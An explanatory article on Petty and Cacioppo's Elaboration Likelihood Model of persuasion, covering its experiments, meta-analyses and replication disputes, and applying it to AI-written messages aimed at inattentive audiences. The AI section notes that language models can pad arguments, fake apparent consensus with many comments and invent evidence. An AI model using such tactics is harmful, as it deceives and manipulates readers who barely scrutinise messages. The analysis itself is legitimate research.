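# The Elaboration Likelihood Model and AI-generated persuasion of low-involvement audiences

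## What does the Elaboration Likelihood Model say?

The Elaboration Likelihood Model is a theory of persuasion that the American social psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the late 1970s and early 1980s. According to the theory, the way a message persuades depends on how much the reader thinks about it. Readers who think hard respond mainly to the arguments, while those who think little respond mainly to simpler things, such as who is speaking or how much they have to say. Researchers now use the theory to study how text from language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, could sway large audiences who pay little attention.

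Petty and Cacioppo developed the Elaboration Likelihood Model to explain conflicting results in persuasion research. They proposed that people in different experiments had been doing different amounts of thinking. According to *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986), nearly everything researchers had studied increased persuasion in some experiments, had no effect in others and reduced it in still others. Expert speakers, for example, were sometimes more persuasive than non-experts, sometimes no different and sometimes less persuasive. *Psychological Processes Underlying Persuasion* (Petty and Briñol, 2008) recounts that people also often learned a message without changing their minds, and changed their minds without learning the message. This contradicted an older view that a message persuades people by teaching them its content.

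### The basic terms

In this literature, an attitude is a general evaluation of something, such as a person, product, or policy. In *Attitudes*, Tormala and Rucker (2025) describe attitudes as people's likes and dislikes, but also count neutrality as an attitude. Persuasion is any attitude change that results from exposure to a message.

Elaboration is how much careful thought a person gives to information relevant to an issue. The person compares the arguments with what they already know, draws inferences, and usually has thoughts that weren't in the message. Petty and Cacioppo give the example of a US Treasury Secretary who proposes a tax increase. One citizen goes to the library, consults tax attorneys and reworks his own taxes under the new system. Another supports the plan because he trusts the Secretary, or rejects it because he opposes all tax increases. The model assumes that both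 want to hold an attitude that is correct by their own standards, but they differ in how much work they will do to form one.

How much thought a person gives a message depends on their motivation and ability, and careful thinking requires both. Motivation is whether they want to evaluate the message. Ability is whether they can, which depends on things like background knowledge, distraction and how clearly the message is written. A reader who cares a great deal but cannot follow the argument may have to rely on the author's credentials instead.

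Motivation can come from involvement, meaning how much an issue matters to someone personally, or from responsibility for a decision. It can also come from need for cognition, a stable tendency to enjoy effortful thinking, which Cacioppo and Petty created a questionnaire to measure in 1982, according to Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model*. So an audience with no stake in an issue can still include people who think hard about it because they like thinking.

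When people's motivation and ability to think about a message are both high, their attitudes change mostly through the merits of its arguments. Petty and Cacioppo call this the central route. When either is low, any change comes mostly from cues, which are features that can sway a person without any weighing of the arguments. They call this the peripheral route. The two routes are the ends of a continuum that runs from no thought about the arguments to scrutiny of every one, and cues become relatively more important as scrutiny falls. A half-attentive reader can be influenced by both a good argument and a liking for the speaker.

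Thinking more about a message can increase or reduce agreement, because it helps a reader see what is right with a strong argument and what is wrong with a weak one. Researchers therefore define an argument as strong if people who consider it carefully have mostly favourable thoughts about it, and weak if they have mostly objections. When an issue becomes more relevant to the reader, a strong message becomes more persuasive and a weak one less so. Distraction has the reverse effect. It interrupts the favourable thoughts that a strong message would have prompted, but it also interrupts objections to a weak message, which can make the weak message more persuasive.

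Careful thinking can also be biased. A couple shopping for their first mortgage want the best loan and do not much care which bank offers it, so they can weigh the offers fairly. Parents deciding whether their own children are delinquents may think just as hard, but they have a stake in the answer. The model allows for both relatively objective and relatively biased elaboration, and Petty and Cacioppo suspect that pure cases of either are rare.

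### The examination experiment

Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, tested the trade-off between arguments and cues on 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri. The students thought they were rating the broadcast quality of tapes for the university. After reading a little background, they listened through headphones to a man arguing that final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive examination in their main subject to graduate. The researchers had picked a proposal that went against the students' views.

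The experiment varied three things. The background material told half the students that policy changes would come the following year, and the other half that they would come in ten years, long after these students had left. Half were told that the tape drew on a report by a class at a local high school, and the rest that it drew on one by the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, chaired by a Princeton professor. Finally, half heard strong arguments, which relied on statistics and other data, for example that such exams had reversed a decline in test scores at other universities. The other half heard weak arguments, which relied on opinion and anecdote, for example that a friend of the author had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job.

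Both versions contained eight arguments and were the same length, to avoid a problem that Petty and colleagues saw in a similar experiment. *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken, 1980) had compared a message with six arguments to one with two. Petty and colleagues objected that people can notice that a message has many arguments without thinking about any of them.

Afterwards the students rated the examination proposal, and the researchers converted the ratings to standard scores. On this scale, zero is the average across everyone in the study, and one unit is roughly one standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers spread around their average. (When answers follow a bell curve, about two thirds fall within one standard deviation of the average.) The group averages were as follows.

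| Attitude to the examination | Strong arguments, expert source | Strong arguments, non-expert source | Weak arguments, expert source | Weak arguments, non-expert source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High involvement (next year) | 0.64 | 0.61 | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| Low involvement (in ten years) | 0.40 | −0.12 | 0.25 | −0.64 |

Among students who might have to sit the exam, strong arguments beat weak ones by about 1.1 standard deviations, averaged over the two sources, while the expert beat the high-school class by only about 0.1. Among students who would escape the exam, the gap between strong and weak arguments was only about 0.3, and the expert's advantage was about 0.7. Only the 1.1 and 0.7 gaps were statistically reliable. Involved students therefore relied mainly on the arguments, while uninvolved students relied mainly on the source.

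The model predicts this pattern, but some of the details are less clear. About two years later, the researchers also surveyed 18 students who heard no message, and their average was −0.18. Only two of the eight groups differed reliably from that baseline, and both were involved students who had heard strong arguments. So the experiment shows a difference between an expert and a non-expert source among uninvolved students, but it does not firmly show that the expert changed their attitudes compared with hearing no message. With around 18 students per group, it could easily have missed a real effect.

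The experiment also may not have cleanly separated source from argument, because students seem to have judged the speaker's qualifications partly by what he said. On an 11-point scale, they rated the expert source only about one point more qualified than the high-school class (6.8 against 5.7). Strong arguments led to ratings almost three points higher than weak ones on the same scale (7.6 against 4.9).

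Memory explained very little of the students' agreement. Involved students recalled no more arguments than uninvolved ones, and students who recalled more were no more likely to agree. This fits the model, in which people are persuaded by their own evaluation of an argument, whether or not they remember it.

### One feature, several roles

Expertise worked as a cue in the examination experiment. Under the model, it can also affect persuasion in other ways, as can almost any feature of a message, its source, its setting or its audience. Petty and Briñol describe these ways, and which one applies depends largely on how much the audience thinks about the message.

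When people are thinking very little, an expert's name serves only as a reason to agree. When they are thinking a moderate amount, facts about the source can change how much they think. In one experiment that Petty and Briñol describe, people read a message more carefully when they doubted the source's trustworthiness than when the source was clearly trustworthy. When people are already thinking hard, a source can itself be an argument. For example, the attractiveness of a person who endorses a beauty product is some evidence about the product. A source can also bias careful thinking, particularly when the arguments are mixed and could be read either way. An expert's name then makes the reader's thoughts more favourable.

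Petty and Briñol add that a source can also affect how much confidence people have in thoughts they have already had. Tormala, Briñol and Petty gave people a strong or a weak message about a new pain reliever, and only afterwards told them whether the information came from a federal research agency or from a 14-year-old's class report. The agency was more persuasive than the class report when the arguments were strong, but less persuasive when they were weak. Readers of the weak message had already thought of objections, and they trusted those objections more when they learned that the information came from a credible source.

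Under this theory, there is no general answer to whether experts are more persuasive, so the contradictory findings of the 1970s are to be expected. Critics object that a theory in which expertise may help, hurt or do nothing can explain almost any result after the fact.

### A route is something that happens in a reader

In the Elaboration Likelihood Model, the same content can persuade one reader by the central route and another by the peripheral route, although people often talk as if a page of statistics were a "central" message and a celebrity photograph a "peripheral" one. Petty and Cacioppo imagine a cigarette advertisement that shows a man and a woman riding through mountain scenery, above a list of twenty reasons why the brand is best. Smokers over fifty may care about tar content, and they can change their minds by the central route if the reasons address it well. Teenage smokers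 may care mostly about the image a brand gives them, so the riders are the relevant information for them, and the picture can also persuade by the central route. Non-smokers over fifty just find the scenery pleasant, and any liking it produces is momentary. Teenage non-smokers may be briefly impressed by the number of reasons.

One advertisement can persuade by either route, and its picture and text can each serve as an argument or a cue, depending on the reader. Petty and Cacioppo define an argument as any information that helps a person judge something on the dimensions that person considers central. A list of statistics is an argument for a reader who works out what the statistics imply, but a cue for one who notices only that there are many of them.

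The peripheral route can also take effort. Petty and Cacioppo compare it to the way a student who hasn't studied for a multiple-choice exam might guess, reasoning that "a" is seldom the right answer and that "c" has come up twice already. The student may be thinking quite hard, but not about the subject of the exam.

### Why the amount of thinking is supposed to matter later

Two people can form the same attitude from a message by different routes. The model predicts that the attitude based on more thought will last longer, resist opposing messages better and guide behaviour more strongly.

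The explanation is mostly about memory. To evaluate each new argument, people have to recall what they already know about the issue. A cue may prompt them to do this only once, or not at all. Repeated recall ties the attitude to its supporting reasons and makes both easier to retrieve. People can then use those reasons when someone attacks the attitude, and an attitude that comes to mind easily is more likely to affect what they do. Petty and Cacioppo suggest that confidence also matters, since people who remember having thought an issue through may be slower to give up their attitude.

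Chaiken found some early support for the claim about persistence. About ten days after her first experiment, an experimenter telephoned the participants, pretending to conduct a campus opinion survey. Opinion change based on the content of the message had lasted better than change based on liking for the speaker.

The prediction is limited to comparisons between people who heard the same message and whose attitudes changed by the same amount. Petty and Cacioppo accept that cues can produce durable attitudes if people encounter them often enough, which is how they account for repetitive advertising and political posters. A short-lived attitude may also be enough for a campaign if it lasts until the purchase or the vote. People who have bought the product or backed the candidate may then have more reason to think about the next message on the subject.

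### A close relative: the heuristic-systematic model

Shelly Chaiken independently developed a similar theory, the heuristic-systematic model, at about the same time. It distinguishes systematic processing, which is effortful scrutiny of information, from heuristic processing, in which people apply rules of thumb such as "experts know best". Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2015), in *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing*, explain that people prefer heuristic processing and begin systematic processing only when rules of thumb leave them less confident than they want to be. They also stress that the two modes can run together. In an experiment by Chaiken and Maheswaran, participants read a description of a new answering machine, attributed either to *Consumer Reports*, a respected product-testing magazine, or to a leaflet from the discount chain Kmart. When the decision seemed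 unimportant, participants went by the source. When it seemed important and the source and arguments pointed in opposite directions, they went by the arguments. When the two agreed, both influenced their judgments, and when the arguments were mixed, the source affected how participants thought about them. Chaiken and Ledgerwood say that the Elaboration Likelihood Model, by contrast, treats its two routes as mutually exclusive. That seems too strong as a reading of Petty and Cacioppo's 1986 text, in which cues become relatively less important as people think more but still have some influence. The theories therefore differ less in practice than their vocabularies suggest.

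### Why researchers apply the model to AI

The Elaboration Likelihood Model is still applied to ordinary marketing. *From advertisements to word of mouth* (Teeny and Petty, 2026) uses it to analyse how advertisements and word of mouth influence consumers. Once a language model is running, producing another message costs very little, as does adapting a message for a different group of readers. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) calls these systems scalable tools for tailoring messages and includes the Elaboration Likelihood Model in its theoretical background.

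People's attention has not grown to match the number of messages. In 1981, Petty and colleagues were already quoting the remark that it "may be irrational to scrutinize the plethora of counterattitudinal messages received daily." A message sent to millions of people will mostly reach people who have other things to do and no particular stake in the issue. According to the model, arguments should count for less and cues for more under these conditions, so it is a natural starting point for studying what cheap machine-written persuasion could do.

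Finding out requires comparing results, which experiments on AI messages mostly report in one of two units. The first is the percentage point. If people rate their support for a policy from 0 to 100, and the average is 50 without a message and 55 with one, the effect is 5 percentage points. The same unit describes changes in the share of people who do something. If the share who sign a petition rises from 20% to 23%, the effect is 3 percentage points. These are different quantities, so a 5-point shift in average support does not mean that 5% of people changed sides.

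The second unit is the standard deviation, as in the examination experiment. Researchers divide the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the answers are. This lets them compare studies that used different scales. If answers on a 0 to 100 scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, a 5-point shift is 0.2 standard deviations. If people give similar answers to begin with and the standard deviation is 10 points, the same shift is 0.5 standard deviations.

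Hölbling and colleagues needed this kind of conversion because the seven studies they combined, with 17,422 participants, had used 5-point scales, 101-point scales and simple counts of who complied. They found an average difference between AI and human persuaders of 0.02 standard deviations, which they could not distinguish from zero. On a 0 to 100 scale with a standard deviation of 25, that is about half a point. This average doesn't show how persuasive either was, and the results varied a good deal between studies.

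## What does the model predict about AI messages to inattentive people?

The Elaboration Likelihood Model's predictions about AI-written messages come from its general postulates, because the 1986 statement of the model does not mention machines. To a reader, an AI-written message is a text with certain features, perhaps with a label naming its origin, and the model applies to it as it would to text from any other source. Petty and Cacioppo set out the most important postulate in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, a trade-off in which cues become relatively more important as people become less willing or less able to examine arguments.

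The model leads to six predictions about AI messages that reach a low-involvement audience. Nearly all of them concern differences between people who think more about a message and people who think less, so an average for a whole population can rarely confirm or refute them.

### 1. Argument quality should matter little, and cues more

People have to read a message closely to tell its good arguments from its bad ones, so the quality of the arguments should have less effect on people who skim. The examination experiment showed this pattern with a taped speech. *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness* (Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, 1983) reports it for a magazine advertisement that featured either sports celebrities or ordinary citizens. The quality of the arguments had more effect on students with high involvement in the product, and the choice of endorser had more effect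 on those with low involvement.

The prediction would be in doubt if strong AI-written arguments beat weak ones by as wide a margin among uninvolved readers as among involved ones. An older experiment without AI produced roughly that result. In *The Impact of Repetition-Induced Familiarity on Agreement With Weak and Strong Arguments*, Moons, Mackie and Garcia-Marques (2009) showed 39 women at a Californian university short arguments for a compulsory examination. Half believed that their own university was considering the exam, which made them the involved group, and half believed that a distant university was. They rated their agreement with each argument from 1 to 7. The uninvolved students gave strong arguments an average of 5.01 and weak ones 3.34, a gap of 1.67 points. Among the involved students, the gap was 1.47 points.

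That is a problem for the model, but a smaller one than it seems. The students rated the arguments one at a time, which makes almost anyone pay attention to content, and they did not rate the examination itself. Nothing prompts a person scrolling past a post to pay that kind of attention. Still, some arguments may be weak enough for a reader to notice at a glance.

### 2. More arguments should persuade, even weak ones

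This prediction rests on an experiment that Petty and Cacioppo published in 1984 as *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality*. Researchers had generally assumed that extra arguments persuade by giving people more to think about. Petty and Cacioppo proposed that extra arguments could also persuade people who do not think about them, because those people simply assume that more reasons make a better case.

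A Japanese-language summary, *petty cacioppo 特集論拠の質と数は区別しよう* (2016), describes an experiment in which Petty and Cacioppo randomly assigned 168 students to read a case for a compulsory final examination. The case contained either three or nine arguments, which were either strong or weak, and the exam would begin either the next year or in ten years. The researchers chose the arguments from a pilot survey and matched the strong and weak sets on other qualities, such as how hard they were to understand. Afterwards the students rated the proposal on four nine-point scales, such as good or bad and beneficial or harmful, and listed their thoughts.

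When the exam was ten years away, the number of arguments affected the students' attitudes, but their quality did not. When it was a year away, quality mattered. Number had no overall effect on these more involved students because adding strong arguments made the message more persuasive, while adding weak ones made it less so.

This prediction is particularly relevant to AI because a language model can write nine arguments as easily as three. Suppose someone asks for ten reasons to support a policy, but only three good ones exist. The other seven will be padding. The Elaboration Likelihood Model predicts that the padding will impress readers who notice only the length of the list, but will give careful readers more to object to.

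Messages with more arguments are usually longer, so it is hard to know whether a skimming reader responds to the number of arguments or to the length. Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, cite the 1984 result in support of a rule of thumb that leads people to find long messages more persuasive than short ones. A test with AI messages could separate the two by comparing texts of equal length, one with three arguments and one with nine.

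An older result points the other way. Chaiken found in 1980 that six arguments changed involved readers' opinions more than two did, but the extra arguments made no significant difference to uninvolved readers, who responded to how likable the communicator was. A later study, *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments*, compared nine arguments of moderate quality with three, and created high involvement by letting students vote on their own final exam questions. Neither the number of arguments nor involvement had a significant overall effect on any measure. The absence of an overall effect is weak evidence about uninvolved students, because an overall effect averages them with involved ones. Chaiken's result is the more serious challenge, because uninvolved readers had an obvious cue in the number of arguments and apparently did not use it.

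The model predicts that inattentive readers will respond more to an AI message with nine weak arguments than to one with three. A study large enough to detect this difference would count against the model if it found none.

### 3. Source labels should matter most to those who think least

A label such as "written by AI" or "reviewed by doctors" is quick to read, and readers who stop there have little else to judge the message by. Readers who work through the arguments can judge it by those as well. So if two groups see the same text under different labels, their attitudes should differ less the more they think about it. Petty and colleagues found this pattern in the examination experiment.

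The model does not predict whether an AI label makes a message more or less persuasive. Some people may see a machine as a neutral expert, and others as a source of confident mistakes. Either belief can serve as a rule of thumb, and the model predicts only that the rule has the most influence on people who use little else to judge the message. To predict the direction of the effect, researchers first need to ask a comparable group what they think of AI as a source.

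If an AI label affects careful readers as much as careless ones, that would count against the model, but only if the arguments are clearly strong or clearly weak. When the arguments are mixed, a source can also bias careful thinking.

### 4. Repetition, fluent prose and apparent consensus should help

Repetition has the best-documented effect of the three. Moons and colleagues recount a 1977 experiment in which people guessed whether statements such as "Lithium is the lightest of all metals" were true. A week later, the participants rated statements they had already seen, including false ones, as truer than new ones. One explanation is that familiar statements are easier to take in, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth. If so, polished writing should also seem truer on first reading, because it too is easy to take in.

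To explain why consensus persuades, Petty and Cacioppo draw on the psychologist Leon Festinger, who argued that people judge whether their opinions are correct partly by comparing them with other people's. Apparent agreement makes them more confident. Someone who doesn't look closely will mistake a hundred AI-generated comments for agreement among a hundred people.

Moons and colleagues tested repetition in the experiment described under the first prediction. Students rated arguments that included four they had seen once before, for six seconds each, and four new ones. Uninvolved students agreed more with the repeated arguments (4.57 against 3.78), and the benefit was similar for weak and strong ones. Among involved students, repetition raised agreement with strong arguments from 4.32 to 5.17, but not with weak ones (3.34 when new, 3.20 when repeated). This is close to what the model predicts,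 because repetition helped weak arguments only among students who had little reason to examine them.

Repetition can also change how much people think about a message. Claypool, Mackie, Garcia-Marques and colleagues (2004) found in *The Effects of Personal Relevance and Repetition on Persuasive Processing* that repeating a message increased scrutiny when the topic was personally relevant and reduced it when it was not. Interested readers may use a second exposure to look for flaws, while uninterested ones may feel they have already dealt with the matter. This could explain why repetition lowered agreement with weak arguments in a 1989 experiment but made weak messages more persuasive in a 2001 experiment.

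The prediction fails if repetition, polish or a show of agreement does not change inattentive readers' views. It also fails if these features help weak arguments just as much among attentive readers.

### 5. The resulting attitudes should fade quickly and guide action poorly

If the same AI-written post moves two groups by 6 points, one that thought about it and one that barely read it, the model predicts that the first group will keep more of the shift a month later. That group should also give up less of it after reading the opposing case, and more of its members should act on their new opinion. If the shift lasted equally well in both groups, that would be evidence against the model.

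A fair test would compare groups that read the same post and initially shifted by the same amount, since a group that shifted more at first could still show a larger shift a month later. Comparing a long conversation with a short advertisement would be unfair because they differ in content as well as in how much thought they provoke.

Field campaigns are harder to interpret because automated messages can cheaply renew a cue-based attitude with constant reminders. An opinion that lasts through a six-month campaign may be a cue-based attitude that would have vanished within two weeks without them. Only a study with one exposure and a delayed follow-up can show whether the attitude lasts without reminders.

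### 6. Personalisation that raises relevance should help strong arguments and hurt weak ones

Telling readers that a policy will affect their own town next year gives them a reason to think about it, so this detail should make a strong argument more persuasive and a weak one less persuasive. If it helped weak arguments as much as strong ones, it would be working by some means other than increasing scrutiny.

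Personalisation also often works by changing the arguments themselves. Petty and Cacioppo describe studies by Mark Snyder and Kenneth DeBono of people who differ in how much they care about the image they present to others. Two coffee advertisements used the same picture of a couple in a candlelit room, but one slogan promised a cosy evening and the other described the flavours in the blend. Across several products, image-conscious people offered to pay more after seeing the image advertisements, and the rest offered more after seeing the ones about the product's qualities. Petty and Cacioppo believe both groups were on the central route, each judging the product by what mattered to them.

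An AI system that rewrites a message around a reader's concerns may therefore give that reader a stronger argument without making them think any harder. To test the sixth prediction, researchers have to keep the arguments fixed and change only how relevant the issue seems.

### A worked example

The predictions imply that the best message depends on who is in the audience. In an example with invented numbers, an audience consists of thinkers, who examine the arguments, and non-thinkers, who respond mostly to cues. (Real audiences form a continuum, but two groups are enough to show the logic.) Message A has strong arguments and few cues, and moves thinkers by 12 points and non-thinkers by 3. Message B has weak arguments and many cues. It moves non-thinkers by 6 points, but thinkers notice its faults and move 4 points the other way.

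Let h be the share of thinkers, as a fraction between 0 and 1. The average effect of each message is the effect on each group, weighted by that group's share:

- Message A: 12h + 3(1 − h) = 3 + 9h
- Message B: −4h + 6(1 − h) = 6 − 10h

The two messages do equally well when 3 + 9h = 6 − 10h, which gives h = 3/19, or about 16%. When thinkers make up less than that share of the audience, B does better despite its worse arguments. With 10% thinkers, for example, B averages 5.0 points and A averages 3.9.

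A sender has to choose between strong arguments and cues only if there is a reason not to use both. There often was, because good arguments take research and skill, and a poster or a thirty-second advertisement has little room for them. Suppose AI supplies both with no extra effort or expense, in a Message C that moves thinkers by 12 points, as A does, and non-thinkers by 6, as B does. Message C's average effect is 12h + 6(1 − h) = 6 + 6h.

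| Share of thinkers | Message A: strong arguments, few cues | Message B: weak arguments, many cues | Message C: strong arguments, many cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 10% | 3.9 | 5.0 | 6.6 |
| 16% | 4.4 | 4.4 | 7.0 |
| 30% | 5.7 | 3.0 | 7.8 |
| 50% | 7.5 | 1.0 | 9.0 |

In this example, message C is never worse than A or B, so the sender no longer needs to know the share of thinkers. Its advantage over the better of the two is largest, about 2.5 points, at the break-even point, where A and B do equally well. C also does exactly as well as identifying every thinker and sending them A while sending everyone else B.

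It also changes whether the sender benefits from an inattentive audience. If an event makes the issue more relevant and the share of thinkers rises by 10 percentage points, Message B, which has only weak arguments, loses one point on average, while Message C gains 0.6.

The example assumes that the cues in C do not put off people who think about the message, which may be false for a celebrity or a crowd of suspiciously similar comments. It also assumes that there are strong arguments for the position. Petty and Cacioppo point out that experimenters can choose topics with strong arguments or make up supporting information, but persuaders outside experiments often have a case that the audience can rebut or cannot follow. Language models can reduce both problems by explaining a complicated case simply and by inventing evidence. Under the Elaboration Likelihood Model, an invented statistic is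 a strong argument if people who think about it respond favourably, though their response may change if somebody checks it.

If Message C moves an inattentive audience by 6 points, researchers cannot tell from that result alone whether the arguments or the cues were responsible. They would have to vary the two separately, as Petty and Cacioppo did in 1984, even though a real sender would have no reason to.

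### Which predictions could turn out to be wrong?

A prediction has scientific value only if some result would contradict it. Few results would contradict the elaboration likelihood model, because it allows one feature of a message to play several roles. For example, researchers can use the model to explain any effect of the label "written by AI". If the label makes inattentive readers agree more, it was a positive cue. If they agree less, it was a negative cue, and if nothing happens, perhaps they did not notice it. If it changes the minds of careful readers, it served as an argument, biased their thoughts, or changed how hard they were thinking.

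A defender of the model could explain Chaiken's 1980 result in the same way. Perhaps the likable communicator was such a prominent cue that uninvolved readers ignored the number of arguments, or perhaps the difference between two and six arguments was too small to impress them. Either explanation could be true, but nobody could have derived it from the model beforehand, because the model has no rule for which of two cues will have more influence.

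The definition of argument quality causes a related problem. Researchers identify strong arguments by the reactions of careful readers, so the claim that strong arguments persuade such readers is close to true by definition. If the arguments fail to persuade them, a researcher can conclude that the arguments were not strong after all. The communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe raised this difficulty, and *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) discusses it. The same work notes that many of the successful tests of the claim used Petty and Cacioppo's own research materials. Success with one set of arguments about a university examination is limited evidence about arguments in general.

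The objection is weaker against predictions about how two factors combine. Suppose researchers classify their arguments as strong or weak in a pilot study with people who were asked to think carefully. That classification doesn't determine what happens in the main experiment, where some readers are involved and others are not. The difference in persuasiveness between strong and weak arguments could be smaller among uninvolved readers, the same or larger, and only a smaller difference would fit the model.

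By this standard, the second and sixth predictions are the sharpest. Extra weak arguments should make a message more persuasive to inattentive readers and less persuasive to attentive ones, and added relevance should strengthen the effect of strong messages and weaken that of weak ones. Both predictions require an effect to change direction, which is difficult to produce by accident or to explain away. The fifth is also fairly sharp if the initial shifts are equal. The first is testable, but "little" is not quantified, so a moderate effect of argument quality among uninvolved people would not necessarily refute it.

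The third and fourth predictions are the easiest to defend against contrary results, because a source label or a repeated message can change how much people think, and the model then allows for almost any result. Researchers can limit this by measuring thinking separately, for example by having people list their thoughts, and by committing in advance to the role they expect the label or the repetition to play. Without those steps, if researchers vary only the label on an AI message and report only the average change in attitude, no result can count against the model.

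## How well does the evidence support the model itself?

Petty and Cacioppo's founding experiments fit the Elaboration Likelihood Model well, which is unsurprising because they created the model and designed the experiments. Replication by other researchers, with other topics and larger samples, is a harder test. Effects in later studies have mostly been in the predicted direction, but their size has ranged from large to zero.

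The classic review is Johnson and Eagly's (1989) *Effects of Involvement on Persuasion*, a meta-analysis of 38 studies that compared more and less involved people. A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies and gives more weight to the more precise ones. On average, the more involved people were slightly harder to persuade, by 0.21 standard deviations. But the results varied far more than chance would allow, and Johnson and Eagly proposed an explanation for the variation.

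### Three kinds of involvement

Researchers had been using the word "involvement" for three different states. Outcome-relevant involvement, which the examination experiment created, occurs when a proposal could affect something a person wants, such as graduating. Value-relevant involvement occurs when an attitude is tied to a person's lasting values, as attitudes to abortion or arms control often are. Impression-relevant involvement occurs when people expect others to judge them by the opinion they express, for example because an experimenter has told them they will discuss the topic in an interview.

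Johnson and Eagly then separated strong from weak arguments within each kind. The first two columns of numbers below are theirs, and the third is the first minus the second.

| Kind of involvement | Effect of involvement, strong arguments | Effect of involvement, weak arguments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-relevant | 0.31 | −0.26 | 0.57 |
| Value-relevant | −0.28 | −0.58 | 0.30 |
| Impression-relevant | −0.17 | −0.17 | 0.00 |

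The last column is the one that bears on the model. Suppose involved people average S₁ after strong arguments and W₁ after weak ones, while uninvolved people average S₂ and W₂. Then:

(S₁ − S₂) − (W₁ − W₂) = (S₁ − W₁) − (S₂ − W₂)

The left-hand side is the difference between the two columns. The right-hand side is how much wider the gap between strong and weak arguments is among involved people, which the model predicts will be positive. The equation is exact within one experiment but only approximate here, because some studies used a single set of arguments and so contributed to only one column.

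The pooled studies match the model's prediction for outcome-relevant involvement, which made strong arguments more persuasive and weak ones less so. The gap between them was over half a standard deviation wider among involved people. By contrast, people whose values were at stake (value-relevant involvement) resisted both strong and weak messages, though they resisted strong ones less. The figures for impression-relevant involvement come from only five studies. Johnson and Eagly suggest that people who expect an audience stick to moderate positions that are easy to defend.

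The distinction matters for political messages because an issue can involve someone in one sense but not in another. A retired man may have nothing to gain or lose from a change in abortion law and still hold fierce views about it. If researchers call him uninvolved because the law will never affect him, they will probably overestimate how easily cues can sway him.

Petty and Cacioppo replied in 1990 that the model needs only one kind of involvement. They argued that people think more about a personally important issue, whatever makes it important, and that people with strong values also tend to have firm opinions and plenty of counterarguments, which bias their thinking. Johnson and Eagly had anticipated this argument in a footnote. They accepted that biased processing could in principle explain their results, but considered it premature to merge the categories of involvement.

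Their data cannot settle the dispute, because the two groups of studies differed in more than the kind of involvement. Participants knew little or nothing about the issue in 15 of the 20 outcome-relevant studies, but in only one of the 15 value-relevant studies. A Purdue University dissertation, *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, reports some support for the idea that involvement produces even-handed thinking only among people who know little about the topic. This fits the reply, which attributes much of the difference to prior knowledge. The dispute matters less than it seems for predicting a message's effect, because both sides expect people who care about a value-laden issue to resist the message.

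### Results that depended on who ran the study

The outcome-relevant average combines results that differed by research group. Johnson and Eagly noticed that Petty, Cacioppo and their colleagues tended to get the predicted results, while other researchers got weaker ones or none. The main exception was an experiment by Leippe and Elkin, which found very large effects. Leippe, like Petty and Cacioppo, had earned his doctorate at Ohio State University in the late 1970s, so Johnson and Eagly labelled one group "Ohio State" and compared it with everyone else.

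| Outcome-relevant studies | Effect of involvement, strong arguments | Effect of involvement, weak arguments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio State researchers | 0.56 | −0.58 | 1.14 |
| Other researchers | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.13 |

Neither of the two averages for the other researchers differed reliably from zero. Moving Leippe and Elkin's experiment to the other group, or leaving it out, changed little.

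One possible reason is that the Ohio State researchers had written better strong arguments and worse weak ones. Johnson and Eagly had 182 undergraduates rate the arguments from the original messages and found no such difference. The Ohio State researchers may instead have been better at making students feel involved, but 40% of the outcome-relevant studies had no suitable check on that. Johnson and Eagly also raise the possibility that researchers committed to the theory had avoided publishing weak results, which the 1989 data can't rule out.

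The range of topics was also narrow. Sixteen of the 20 outcome-relevant studies concerned university life, and 11 of those concerned compulsory exams. Only one concerned a broader social policy. Telling students that their own university will introduce an exam may turn them against it before they hear the message. Petty and colleagues looked for this effect in 1981 and found no sign of it, but Johnson and Eagly point out that a sample of 18 students was too small to detect it.

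Johnson and Eagly were not trying to test the Elaboration Likelihood Model. They say a test would have compared strong with weak arguments at each level of involvement, which Petty and Cacioppo regard as the more crucial comparison. Christopher Carpenter examined that comparison in *A Meta-Analysis of the ELM's Argument Quality × Processing Type Predictions* (2015). His results broadly favoured the model, with argument quality mattering more when people were likely to be thinking carefully. This makes the pattern harder to dismiss as the product of one laboratory. But a meta-analysis can be biased by which studies get published, so large experiments with plans fixed in advance are stronger evidence.

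### The Many Labs dispute

In one such experiment on need for cognition, in 1983, Cacioppo, Petty and Morris recruited students from the top and bottom thirds of the need for cognition scale and gave them strong or weak arguments for a compulsory exam at their university. Students generally found the strong arguments more compelling, but the gap was wider among those who enjoyed thinking. This interaction accounted for 17% of the variation in ratings that remained after setting aside the experiment's other factors.

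*Many Labs 3* (Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues, 2016) repeated the test in a preregistered study of 2,365 students from 20 universities and colleges in the United States and Canada. The interaction disappeared, accounting for about 0.005% of the remaining variation. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, had an upper limit of 0.2%. Students still rated strong arguments above weak ones, but that effect shrank too, from 59% to 3.3%.

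Several features of the new test might have hidden a real effect. To save time, the team measured need for cognition with six questions instead of the original 34. The short scale was less reliable (0.67 against 0.87, where 1 is perfect), but under the standard correction, this would shrink the interaction by only about a quarter. The two sets of arguments may also have been too alike, but then the interaction should have been stronger at sites where students saw more difference between them, and if anything it was weaker there. The students also completed the task in a half-hour session with nine other tests. Only three of the ten original findings clearly reappeared, so the failure was not limited to persuasion research.

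Petty and Cacioppo published a list of possible limitations of the Many Labs procedure in 2016. The following year, Luttrell, Petty and Xu tested some of them by running that procedure alongside a revised one, closer to the original experiment. The predicted interaction appeared only under the revised procedure.

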